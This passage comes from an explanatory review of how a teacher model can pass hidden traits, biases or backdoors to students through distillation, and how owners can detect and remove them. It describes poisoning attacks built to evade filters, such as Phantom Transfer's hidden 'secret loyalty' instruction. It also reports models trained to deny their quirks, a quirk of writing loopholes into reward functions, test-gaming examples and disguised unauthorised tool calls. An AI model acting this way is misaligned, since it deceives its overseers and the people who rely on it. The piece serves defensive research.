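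The defence depends on the detector, because students did clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training responses were altered. At 50% or less, they did about as well as students trained on normal responses. A distiller can also clean up the data. Simple paraphrasing didn't help, but students could learn from the responses again after a 14-billion-parameter model rewrote them in a plain, consistent style. The defence then only makes the distiller pay for the rewriting.

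### The dispute over American models

These defences became a matter of government policy in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named the same three laboratories as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to reduce what they gain.

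Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to companies using it secretly, against the provider's terms, to copy abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using the original for biological weapons or cyberattacks. On this view, a provider has no duty to be a good teacher to anyone who took its outputs by fraud.

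China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral, common practice by which models learn from one another, and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. It accused the United States of using state power to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, which would explain why American companies have lobbied governments instead of suing.

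The same altered response can protect the provider's investment and be tampering by the student owner's standard, because the provider deliberately and secretly makes the student worse. Whether the owner had permission to use the outputs affects who is to blame, but not what the student learns. The student's errors also affect people who later rely on it, even though they broke no agreement with the provider.

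The safety argument supports keeping abilities out of models without safeguards, but spoiling the teacher's outputs may not do that. In Jiang's experiments, no defence lowered the student's programming score by more than about 3%, and programming is probably the tested skill closest to cyberattack. A student trained on spoiled outputs could therefore be less reliable in ordinary conversation but just as useful to an attacker.

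A provider can also withhold information, which doesn't require misleading anyone. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. These safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Reuters, 2026). Jiang's results suggest that this should hurt students in mathematics, but Anthropic's figure measures how much data distillers obtained, not how well their students learned. *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that fewer than 0.1% of detections were false positives, but that here too honest customers could lose out, since they might have to pay for requests the system had wrongly blocked.

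The US agencies describe companies that respond to these measures by spreading their requests over many providers and checking the quality of responses for signs of a defence. Even so, an owner who can't be sure they have removed every altered response has less reason to distil. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, similarly argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

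### Paying suppliers by their measured influence

A developer might reward good data more fairly by paying teachers according to how much they contributed. Some researchers and companies have proposed that AI developers pay authors this way, using attribution methods such as TRAK to identify the training texts behind each output. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found that such a scheme is not incentive-compatible, because the developer can reduce the payments by changing how the model trains and so has a reason to act against the scheme's purpose.

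Methods such as TRAK can underrate the influence of a text the model has learned well, because such a text produces a small gradient, like the well-learned facts in an earlier section. A developer can therefore lower an author's score by training the model more on that author's work. The developer can lower the score further by making the model unlearn texts that are free to use, which makes those texts' gradients larger.

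Keating and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained on 20 books. They treated 15 as books whose authors were entitled to payment and five as free, and repeated the test with different divisions of the books. For each output, they split one dollar among the authors and the free books according to which passages scored highest under TRAK or another method, LoGra.

| Training | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra | Accuracy in predicting the authors' text |
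|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
| Extra training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% |
| The same, with strong unlearning of free books | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% |

The developer didn't have to falsify data, break the payment rules or know which attribution method applied. But the claim that the model kept all the value of the authors' work is only partly convincing. After the strongest treatment, a judge model matched the model's writing to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%, but the treated model's accuracy in predicting the authors' text fell by almost 20 points. A developer would have to weigh that loss against the savings.

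The experiment didn't test how suppliers would respond. But if the scores work as Keating and colleagues suggest, a supplier could earn less from material the student had mastered than from material it still got wrong, which is the opposite of what an owner would want to reward.

### Teachers with no motive, and teachers told to mislead

Incentives don't affect a teacher that isn't pursuing a payoff. A model with a preference for owls gains nothing when its student picks up that preference, and the threat of a cancelled contract would not change the numbers it generates for the student's training. A penalty can only influence the people who supply such a model, by giving them a reason to test it before they supply it.

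A model can also mislead a student because somebody instructs it to. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) showed this in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, where one language model explained problems to a weaker one. Helpful explanations improved the weaker model's answers, and deliberately misleading ones could reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. The weaker model read these explanations while answering but did not train on them.

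Jiang's poisoning tests come closer to distillation, because the teacher itself wrote the wrong answers. It was told to solve each problem but arrive at a wrong answer, and it did not always succeed. On a test of 164 programming problems, replacing 30% of its solutions with ones meant to be wrong should have spoiled about 49, but its score fell by only about two problems, so most of the "wrong" programs evidently still worked. If the same was true of the training data, the student had very little bad code to learn from.

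In mathematics the teacher followed the instruction much better, and roughly four in five of the replaced answers lowered its score. Yet the student's mathematics barely got worse, probably because it was already a capable model and at least 70% of its training answers were untouched. Another likely reason is that wrong answers to thousands of different problems have little in common for a student to learn. The advertisements for Gibble, by contrast, all taught the same thing, and 50 of them among 10,000 examples were enough for a student to learn it.

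## Can corruption be recognised in the teacher's outputs?

An owner who inspects a teacher's data before training the student can still refuse it. The available tests for corruption differ mainly in what they require. Some need only the text, others need a second language model, and the most demanding need the student's weights or even the teacher's.

### Reading and keyword filters

The simplest tests use only the data. A person can read a sample, or a program can search every item for listed words. A program can also count words and flag items containing words that are much more common in the data than in a reference collection.

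These methods work when the poisoned data has distinctive surface features. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran a word-frequency filter on an existing backdoor data set that used the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter flagged every poisoned item and no clean ones. But a version tuned to the attack flagged nothing in a data set about Israeli dishes, which other researchers had built to change a model's behaviour well beyond food.

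Removing a word from the training signal doesn't always stop a student from learning a preference for it. In an experiment from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, students learned from a teacher's probabilities with one commercial name left out of the training loss. The probability that a student would produce the name in a test still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of closely linked words.

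Number lists give a reader even fewer clues. *Subliminal Learning* reports that the researchers read many of their own examples, knowing which trait to look for, and found no sign of it.

### Classification by another language model

An owner can also tell a language model what to look for, have it check each item, and discard the items it flags. Such a judge responds to meaning as well as particular words. When Draganov and colleagues gave a judge a description of how the Israeli dishes attack worked, it flagged every poisoned item and no clean ones. They also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in harmless variations between answers. For each attack, the judge was given the codebook, and it removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

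A judge without such precise instructions does much worse. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which a model in training made unauthorised tool calls that looked like normal work. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, and none of the 13 contained such a call. The researchers then tried a general-purpose model and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts and was right about one. The researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for odd tool calls would probably have found them.

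Prompted classifiers and in-context learning, where a model sees the examples only in its prompt, both failed to detect the traits reliably in subliminal data. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, models couldn't identify the trait even from hundreds or thousands of examples. A model may therefore be able to learn a trait by training on data in which it can't detect that trait.

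### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter gives mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a data set has 1,000,000 items, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It returns 225 true alarms and about 9,998 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

225 / (225 + 9,998) ≈ 2.2%,

or about one in 45. If half the items had been poisoned, the same filter would have been right about 98.9% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be true with only 250 poisoned items, the filter could wrongly flag no more than one clean item in about 4,400.

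An owner who discards every flagged item loses only about 1% of the clean data, which most owners could accept, though 25 poisoned items remain. But accusing the teacher because of a single alarm would usually be a mistake. Checking the flagged items with a second filter that has the same error rates would leave about 203 true alarms and 100 false ones, but only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Two language models that both react to any mention of violence would make the same mistakes.

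Reading items at random is no substitute, because a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of containing any of the 250. Such small numbers are a realistic concern. Draganov and colleagues recount a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a small, roughly fixed number of poisoned examples can compromise a large model, however much clean data surrounds them.

### Looking for outliers

Statistical tests don't require the owner to know what the poison looks like. A model first turns each item into a list of numbers, *h*, that represents its content. In a method called spectral signatures, a program finds the direction *v* in which these lists vary most around their average, h̄, and gives each item the score

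score(i) = [(hᵢ − h̄) · v]².

The owner removes the items with the highest scores. Activation clustering instead divides the items into groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags the items that are isolated after only a few splits.

These methods all work best when the poisoned items are a minority with something in common, such as a trigger. They can also flag good data that is rare, like the first few examples of a new family of malware. No item stands out when the poison is spread thinly across all of them.

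### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues built an attack to get past all these kinds of filter. It is meant to make a student favour a chosen person, country or religion by training it on data that seem to teach only brevity. They were concerned about models with "secret loyalties", which covertly advance somebody's interests.

The teacher received general prompts from the Alpaca collection, along with an instruction to answer briefly and a hidden instruction to love the target. The researchers then deleted every item that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target, such as "Parliament" and "sterling" for the United Kingdom. A language model that had been told about the attack rated each remaining item three times, and they deleted any item in which it detected the slightest favourable sentiment. The items that remained looked ordinary. For example, when asked to explain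 what an API is, the pro-UK teacher answered "A software intermediary."

Answers written by Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1 as well as other Gemma models, so the data worked even when teacher and student came from different model families. To measure success, the researchers asked each student to name its favourite leader, country and so on, in 50 different wordings. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named the target.

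The researchers tried 11 defences, counting the random removal of 10% of the data as a comparison. For six of them, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the treated data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
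| Language model told exactly how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be chance. Even so, only one defence stopped any of the attacks, a classifier trained on examples of the same poison it had to detect. When labelling items as clean or as one of the four targets, it was correct only 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

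Neither the word counts nor the language models flagged more than 6% of any poisoned set. A judge that was told nothing about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned items and 7.8% of a clean set. It probably flagged so few poisoned items because the attackers had already used the same model to delete whatever it could detect. That makes the test somewhat circular, but a real attacker could do the same with any judge on the market.

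The results for outlier tests are less informative. Every item in these data sets came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority for the poisoned items to stand out from. The same is true for an owner who gets all their data from one teacher, but outlier tests might do better for an owner who mixes data from several sources.

Paraphrasing helped more than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. Averaged over the four targets, it cut the rate from about 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini and from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1. The remaining effect is large, considering that a different model had rewritten every answer. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the signal lies in associations between wording and the target that most models learn in pre-training. This would explain why the attack works across model families, and why it was stronger on open-ended prompts, which give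 the teacher more freedom in what to write.

Visible sentiment was not a good guide to the danger. The researchers also produced answers with a steering vector and did not filter them, so many openly praised the target. These answers mostly affected students less than the filtered ones did, which the researchers found confusing.

The attack's strength depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. It worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned items among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so it would work poorly with 250 in a million. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the data, but they did not run a formal test with human reviewers.

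### Scoring examples along a known trait

An owner who has the student's weights, and a particular trait in mind, can estimate how far each example would push the student towards it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or malice. The screening score is

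score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where *v* is the persona vector, *a* stands for the model's activations, *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer in the training data and *y′* is the answer the untrained student would have given. The subtraction matters because training on an answer changes a student little if it would have said much the same anyway. Suppose an answer about a fictional villain scores 0.9 on the malice direction and the student's own answer scores 0.8 (invented numbers). The difference is 0.1. Bad medical advice that scores 0.6, where the student's own advice scores 0.1, has a difference of 0.5 and is the greater risk.

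*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on data sets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the student and measured how malicious it had become. The score worked well for bad medical advice and extreme opinions, where the harm in the data resembled the harm in the test. It was unreliable for faulty mathematics solutions, which can also make a model more malicious but don't sound malicious. A simpler score without the subtraction sometimes failed completely on these solutions.

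The simpler score did well on a real set of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised a model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that scored as safest gave a malice score of 0.8 and the same result on a conversation test. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds without the subtraction, 142 seconds with it, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

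However, activations may contain no trace of a subliminal trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared a base model's average activations on ordinary number lists with those on lists from a teacher that loved a particular animal. The difference was unrelated to the animal's direction in activation space. Gradients did reveal the animal, but only if a steering vector had created the teacher's preference. Even then, the researchers doubted they would have recognised it without already knowing which directions to check.

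Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used probabilities instead. Their score for a response *r* to a prompt *p* is

G(p, r) = log P(r | p, trait instruction) − average of log P(r | p, neutral instructions),

which is positive if an instruction such as "You love owls" makes the response more likely. Averaged over responses that a teacher wrote under that instruction, the teacher's own *G* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative.

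The score is a poor predictor of a single item's effect. Its correlation with how far one training step on an item moved the student towards the trait was between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted the items into ten groups and trained a student on each group, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

Averaging can reveal a bias that is too small to detect reliably in a single item. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for ordinary items and 0.05 for a biased teacher's (invented numbers). The best possible rule for classifying one item would be right about 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 items has a standard error of only 0.01, so the biased teacher's average would be five standard errors above zero. An owner could then reject the whole set with some confidence without being able to identify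 any particular bad item.

### Testing a data set as a whole

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use averaging to predict the result of training without doing any. They run the student on the data, average its activations, add this average to its activations while it answers test questions, and see whether its answers change:

ã = a + α · h̄.

Here *a* is the student's normal activation, h̄ is the average for the data set, and α sets the strength. In tests on data that people and language models had already filtered, keyword searches and a language-model judge detected nothing. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each target.

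| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The probe got the direction right for three targets but greatly underestimated the change for Reagan, and was wrong about New York City. Training on ordinary data also reduced the New York answers, to 0.8%, so something other than the planted bias probably caused that drop. The reported predictions also overstate the probe's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. An owner who hasn't trained the student doesn't know which strength is best. Every item in the biased sets carried the bias, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder.

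The most successful test so far recovers the teacher's hidden instruction as readable text. SALVE, the method introduced in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, relies on the fact that a teacher's responses are, on average, most probable under the instruction that produced them. It works in three steps:

1. With the model's weights fixed, it adjusts a block of numbers that takes the place of a system prompt until the data become as probable as possible.
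2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns those numbers into sentences.
3. It tries each candidate sentence as a real system prompt and keeps those that make the data most probable.

The researchers ran SALVE 20 times on number lists from Qwen teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered text named the right animal 18 times. Seven methods that search for the wording more directly never named it. SALVE also found traits in data from which students had learned nothing. It worked on the preference pairs described earlier, which were selected for sycophancy or misalignment, even when the student was not the model that had selected them.

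SALVE is much better than reading the numbers, and the owner doesn't have to guess the trait first. But the theory behind it assumes that a single instruction shaped all the data. If only 250 items in a million were poisoned, they would barely affect the overall probability, and SALVE would probably describe the other 999,750. An owner should also run it on clean data to learn how often it reports a trait that isn't there.

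An owner who also has the teacher's weights could compare the direction of the student's first training step with the direction the teacher had moved from their shared starting point. In the small digit classifier, this comparison predicted how much would transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* finds no reliable screen of this kind for traits in pre-trained language models, and warns that using one there could give false assurance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for what the weights of several trained students have in common, which requires training on the data first.

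### What inspection can establish

Inspection can prove that an item is false or harmful, or that it contains a known trigger. It can also give good evidence that a whole data set favours a trait, which the owner can then judge by their own standard. It can't show that the teacher intended the effect. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it applies only to the traits and the combination of data that the owner tested.

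In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of training data can depend on what other data it is combined with. They told a teacher to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, so the change came from adding the ordinary lists. An owner who tested the suspicious lists by training a trial student on them alone would have approved them.

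Clarke and colleagues explain this with a form of ridge regression. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a student predicts German from two features, the number task, with a value of 3, and the name Michael, with a value of 1. On the poisoned lists both are always present, so the weights only have to satisfy

3 × (task weight) + 1 × (name weight) = 1.

With a slight penalty on large weights, the task weight is about 0.3 and the name weight is about 0.1, so mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation has little effect. The clean lists contain the task but neither the name nor any German influence, which forces the task weight towards 0 and the name weight towards 1.

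The same thing happened with a harmful trait. A student trained only on examples of a model gaming its tests, under an instruction asking for this, stayed about as misaligned as before. When these examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the student's rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Owners who test a teacher's data by trial training should therefore use the full mixture they plan to train on, and test the resulting student with the prompts in that mixture.

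## Can corruption be recognised in the trained student, and removed without losing the lesson?

After training, an owner can get evidence that the data couldn't provide, by questioning the student and by subtracting its original weights from its new ones to see what changed. But that difference in weights contains everything the student learned, so an owner who doesn't know what the teacher might have passed on can't tell which part to remove.

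Test questions can also miss a trait if they differ too much from the training data, as with the wolf-loving student described earlier. Nief and colleagues found that a student could pick up a preference even when trained with an empty system prompt, but the preference then depended on the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat. Training without that formatting removed the effect. Egan and colleagues trained students on step-by-step answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. These students seldom named their teacher's favourite animal unless the test also asked for reasoning in the training format.

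### Looking for what recurs in the weights

Egan and colleagues designed their method, STIFLE, to find a teacher's trait without knowing in advance what it is. They reason that the trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while different tasks need different skills. If several copies of one model learn different tasks from the same teacher, the trait should change all of them by a similar amount, while the skills should change them by varying amounts.

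The method has five steps:

1. The teacher writes *m* data sets, each for a different task.
2. The owner trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each data set and subtracts the base model's weights from the result. This gives *m* weight changes, Δ₁ to Δₘ.
3. A program averages the weight changes. In this average, Δ̄, the changes peculiar to single tasks largely cancel out.
4. The program measures how much the weight changes vary around their average in each direction. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the weights.
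5. It divides the average in each direction by the variance in that direction.

In symbols, the variation is a matrix S, and the estimated trait direction is û:

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ does the dividing, and the denominator gives the result a length of 1.

An invented example with only two directions shows why the division is necessary.

| | Change along the trait | Change along the skill |
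|---|---|---|
| Data set 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Data set 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Data set 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Data set 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change, (1, 4), points mostly towards the skill, because the students learned much more of the skill than of the trait. After the division it becomes (100, 1), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

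The owner can then subtract that direction from the weight change Δ of any student of the same teacher:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ·û)û.

The number α sets how much to subtract. For a fifth student with a weight change of (1, 3), setting α to 1 leaves about (−0.03, 2.99), so the trait is almost gone and the skill is nearly intact.

### When the estimate is reliable

Egan and colleagues prove that û is close to the trait's direction under three assumptions. First, the trait must push every copy in the same direction, and the size of that push must vary less between copies than the size of any skill's push. Second, the trait's strength must not vary with the strength of any skill across the data sets. Third, the data sets must be varied enough that the changes specific to each task cancel out.

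They measure unevenness by the variance divided by the square of the mean, written ρ. If the average change contains at least as much skill as trait, the share of û's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

(ρ_trait / ρ_skill)² + a small error,

where ρ_skill belongs to the most evenly learned skill. The small error depends on how nearly the last two assumptions hold. In the example, ρ is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill, so the limit is 0.04², or 0.16%. The actual share is about 0.01%.

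The bound follows from the division. The mean divided by the variance equals 1/(ρ × mean), so the trait's result exceeds the skill's by a factor of

(ρ_skill × mean_skill) / (ρ_trait × mean_trait),

which is 100 here. A larger skill makes this factor larger, so the method does not fail just because the teacher taught a great deal.

The proof doesn't help an owner check the assumptions, and the calculation always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait. In the experiments, the program worked with nine weight changes of about 20 million numbers each. With so few changes and so many numbers, there is almost always a direction along which all nine agree exactly, so their agreement is no evidence that the direction is a trait.

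The direction could also be part of the lesson. Suppose the four data sets in the example had also taught the students to give short answers, with a mean change of 2 and a variance of 0.01. Short answers would score 200, twice as much as the trait, and subtracting the estimate would mostly undo a habit the owner may have wanted. The letter-counting skill that passed through unrelated answers in *Beyond Owls* might recur as evenly as a love of owls. A person has to find out what the direction does to the student's behaviour before deciding whether to remove it.

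### Ten tasks and nine animals

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using teachers instructed to love one of nine animals. The ten tasks included number lists, code, mathematics, news summaries, and lists of names, colours and minerals. For each task, they used the other nine to compute the direction, then subtracted it from the student trained on that task.

This is a fair test because the treated student was not used to make the estimate. In every task, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the preference. It did so without reducing the student's performance wherever the researchers measured performance, which they did not do for code. The performance measure was demanding for mathematics, but for the lists it required only that an answer have the right format and vocabulary.

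The owner needs a test for the trait to choose α, so they have to know what the trait is before they can remove it. Egan and colleagues suggest looking for unknown traits by raising α far above 1, which pushes the weights past zero to the opposite sign. Between about 1 and 5, the students began naming the animal again and got much worse at their tasks. Between about 5 and 8, they named it even when asked for their least favourite animal or the capital of France. Above that, their answers became incoherent. An owner who had never thought to ask about butterflies could notice the trait this way. But if a student names butterflies as both its favourite and its least favourite animal, the owner learns only the subject of the trait, not the teacher's attitude to it.

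The experiments used one model, one form of LoRA training, and the same instruction to the teacher for every task. Egan and colleagues argue that missing a trait that transfers unevenly would be fairly harmless, since students would not reliably inherit it. That is reasonable for a general disposition but less so for a backdoor, which needs to work only when someone uses the trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, a student partly acquired a backdoor from its teacher and answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, but none of those with male names. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work. Even if STIFLE found the right direction, ordinary questions might not reveal what that direction did.

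### Students that admit what their teachers hide

Questioning a teacher directly reveals little if it has learned to deny its trait, but a student might learn the trait without learning to hide it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested this using 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B as teachers, each with a different "quirk", such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each teacher learned its quirk from invented documents about a model that behaved that way, and was then trained not to admit it.

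The students started as the same ordinary Llama model that the teachers were made from. They were trained on the teachers' answers to the general instructions in Alpaca, including the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The researchers then asked the teachers and students 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", and a judge model counted how often their answers described the quirk.

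| Standing prompt during the test | Teachers | Teachers, allowing for 35 tries | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gives the model a name | 4% | 6% | 16% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 7% | 10% | 40% |
| Tells the model to state its goal and never deny having one | 22% | 26% | 65% |

Each student's figure is the highest of measurements taken at 35 points during training, and choosing the highest would inflate the figure even if nothing had changed. The middle column estimates how high the teachers' rates would have been if they had been chosen the same way. This inflation explains only a small part of the difference between students and teachers.

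The last prompt strongly pushes a model to confess, so the researchers also trained a student on answers from a Llama model with no quirk. Under that prompt, this student's answers matched 12 of the 14 quirks at most 1.5% of the time each. They matched the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with users, 16.5% of the time each, compared with 97% and 100% for students whose teachers had those quirks. The ordinary Llama model scored 6.5% and 9% on these two before any distillation, so the prompt caused much of the 16.5% rate.

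The students seem able to admit a quirk without having seen it in their training data. The researchers had a judge model remove every answer that displayed the quirk, then trained new students on the text of the remaining answers. These students admitted the quirk about as often as students trained on the text of all the answers. One quirk could hardly have appeared in the data, because its teacher became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on, and each training example contained only one question and one answer. Its student still described the quirk in over 80% of answers under the strongest prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

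An owner wouldn't know which quirk to look for, so the researchers gave samples of the students' and teachers' answers to another model that hadn't been told the quirk. From three answers under the strongest prompt, it identified at least the general subject of the quirk in 78% of trials with students and 38% with teachers. But with 50 answers, it described the quirk exactly in only 49% of trials with students, compared with 62% with teachers. The students' answers often had the right subject but the wrong details. For example, a teacher that praised only researchers from Anthropic produced a student whose answers stated a preference for AI safety researchers in general.

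This model also reported quirks that weren't there. When given 50 answers from the normal teacher's student, it correctly found no quirk only 18% of the time. An owner who uses this method needs a similar control student, because almost any model will report some quirk if the prompt is strong enough.

### Two settings where students admitted much less

The method worked poorly when the student was a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Under the strongest prompt, these students described the quirk in 18% of answers, even less often than their teachers. Size may have contributed, but the more likely cause is that student and teacher didn't start from the same weights. A 70-billion-parameter student from the previous Llama version, which had the same pre-training as the teacher, reached 63%.

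It also worked poorly with teachers trained to hide their quirks with KTO, a different method that trains a model on answers marked as desirable or undesirable. These teachers described their quirks in 0.3% of answers, and their students did so in 7%. Prasanna and colleagues consider two explanations: KTO may have produced a stronger habit of hiding, which then passed to the students, or it may have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their own quirks, leaving the students less to learn from.

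They favour the second explanation. A tool that translates a model's activations into text named the quirk 32% to 41% of the time in the original teachers, but only 5% to 6% in the KTO teachers. Still, some students of the KTO teachers began to admit their quirk and later stopped, as one would expect if they were learning to hide it.

When a student doesn't admit to a quirk, that is therefore weak evidence that its teacher is harmless. Even in the main experiment, one student never admitted to its teacher's quirk of leaving loopholes in the reward functions it wrote.

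### Learning mathematics without the animal

Prasanna and colleagues' second experiment had the opposite aim of passing on a skill without the trait. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that was good at mathematics and was instructed to love owls, wolves or elephants. The student, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on a mix of 40% solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and 60% answers to general instructions, after filters had removed any sign of the animal. The mix included general answers because mathematics alone had passed on too weak an animal preference to study.

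The researchers varied the data but kept the amount of training fixed at 16,000 examples, counting repeats. The table gives averages over the three animals.

| Training data | Named the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40% |
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | About the same |
| 16,000 examples, with questions paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
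| 16,000 examples, with answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% |
| 16,000 examples, with answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

About 15% of the gain in mathematics came from learning to present the final answer in the required format, and the rest was real improvement.

Training the student on fewer examples, repeated more often, worked well for a method that doesn't require the owner to know the trait. The researchers suggest that a student that sees the same examples many times can memorise their wording instead of picking up the faint signal they share. Having few different examples probably matters more than the repetition, since the owl-loving students described earlier went through 10,000 number lists ten times and still acquired the preference.

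This remedy won't suit every lesson. A student can apparently learn a better way of solving problems from a few hundred solutions, but repeating 1,000 of 100,000 unrelated files wouldn't teach it the correct verdicts on the rest. Prasanna and colleagues also caution that a more complex trait may behave differently from a liking for owls.

Paraphrasing whole answers removed most of the preference but also much of the mathematical skill, because the student model wrote the paraphrases and often shortened long solutions. Replacing up to 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own answers was no better, since it reduced the preference and the skill together.

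### Asking for the trait during training

The other successful remedy was inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the student with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the student. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the student later answered in English but still often used capitals.

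This probably works because distillation pushes a student only in proportion to the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's. Suppose an owl-loving teacher gives a certain digit a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.25, a gap of 0.05. If an instruction to love owls raises the student's probability to 0.29, the gap shrinks to 0.01, and training does less to change how the student behaves without the instruction. Differences that come from the teacher's greater skill remain, so the student can still learn from them.

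In Tan and colleagues' test with number lists, ordinary training raised the share of "owl" answers from about 10% to 25%. Any instruction that mentioned owls, even one to hate them, prevented the rise, but an instruction to love birds did not. Similarly, Prasanna and colleagues found that an instruction to love animals in general had little effect, and that the trait weakened as the instruction came closer to naming the right animal. None of the instructions meaningfully reduced the gain in mathematics.

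The owner therefore usually has to know the trait, but Tan and colleagues found an exception. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a trigger and 6,000 of secure code that did not, which normally produces a model that gives harmful answers when the trigger appears. They greatly weakened this backdoor with an instruction that the model had an unusual behaviour when a prompt contained an unusual token, without naming the trigger or the behaviour. The owner would still have to suspect a backdoor of roughly that kind.

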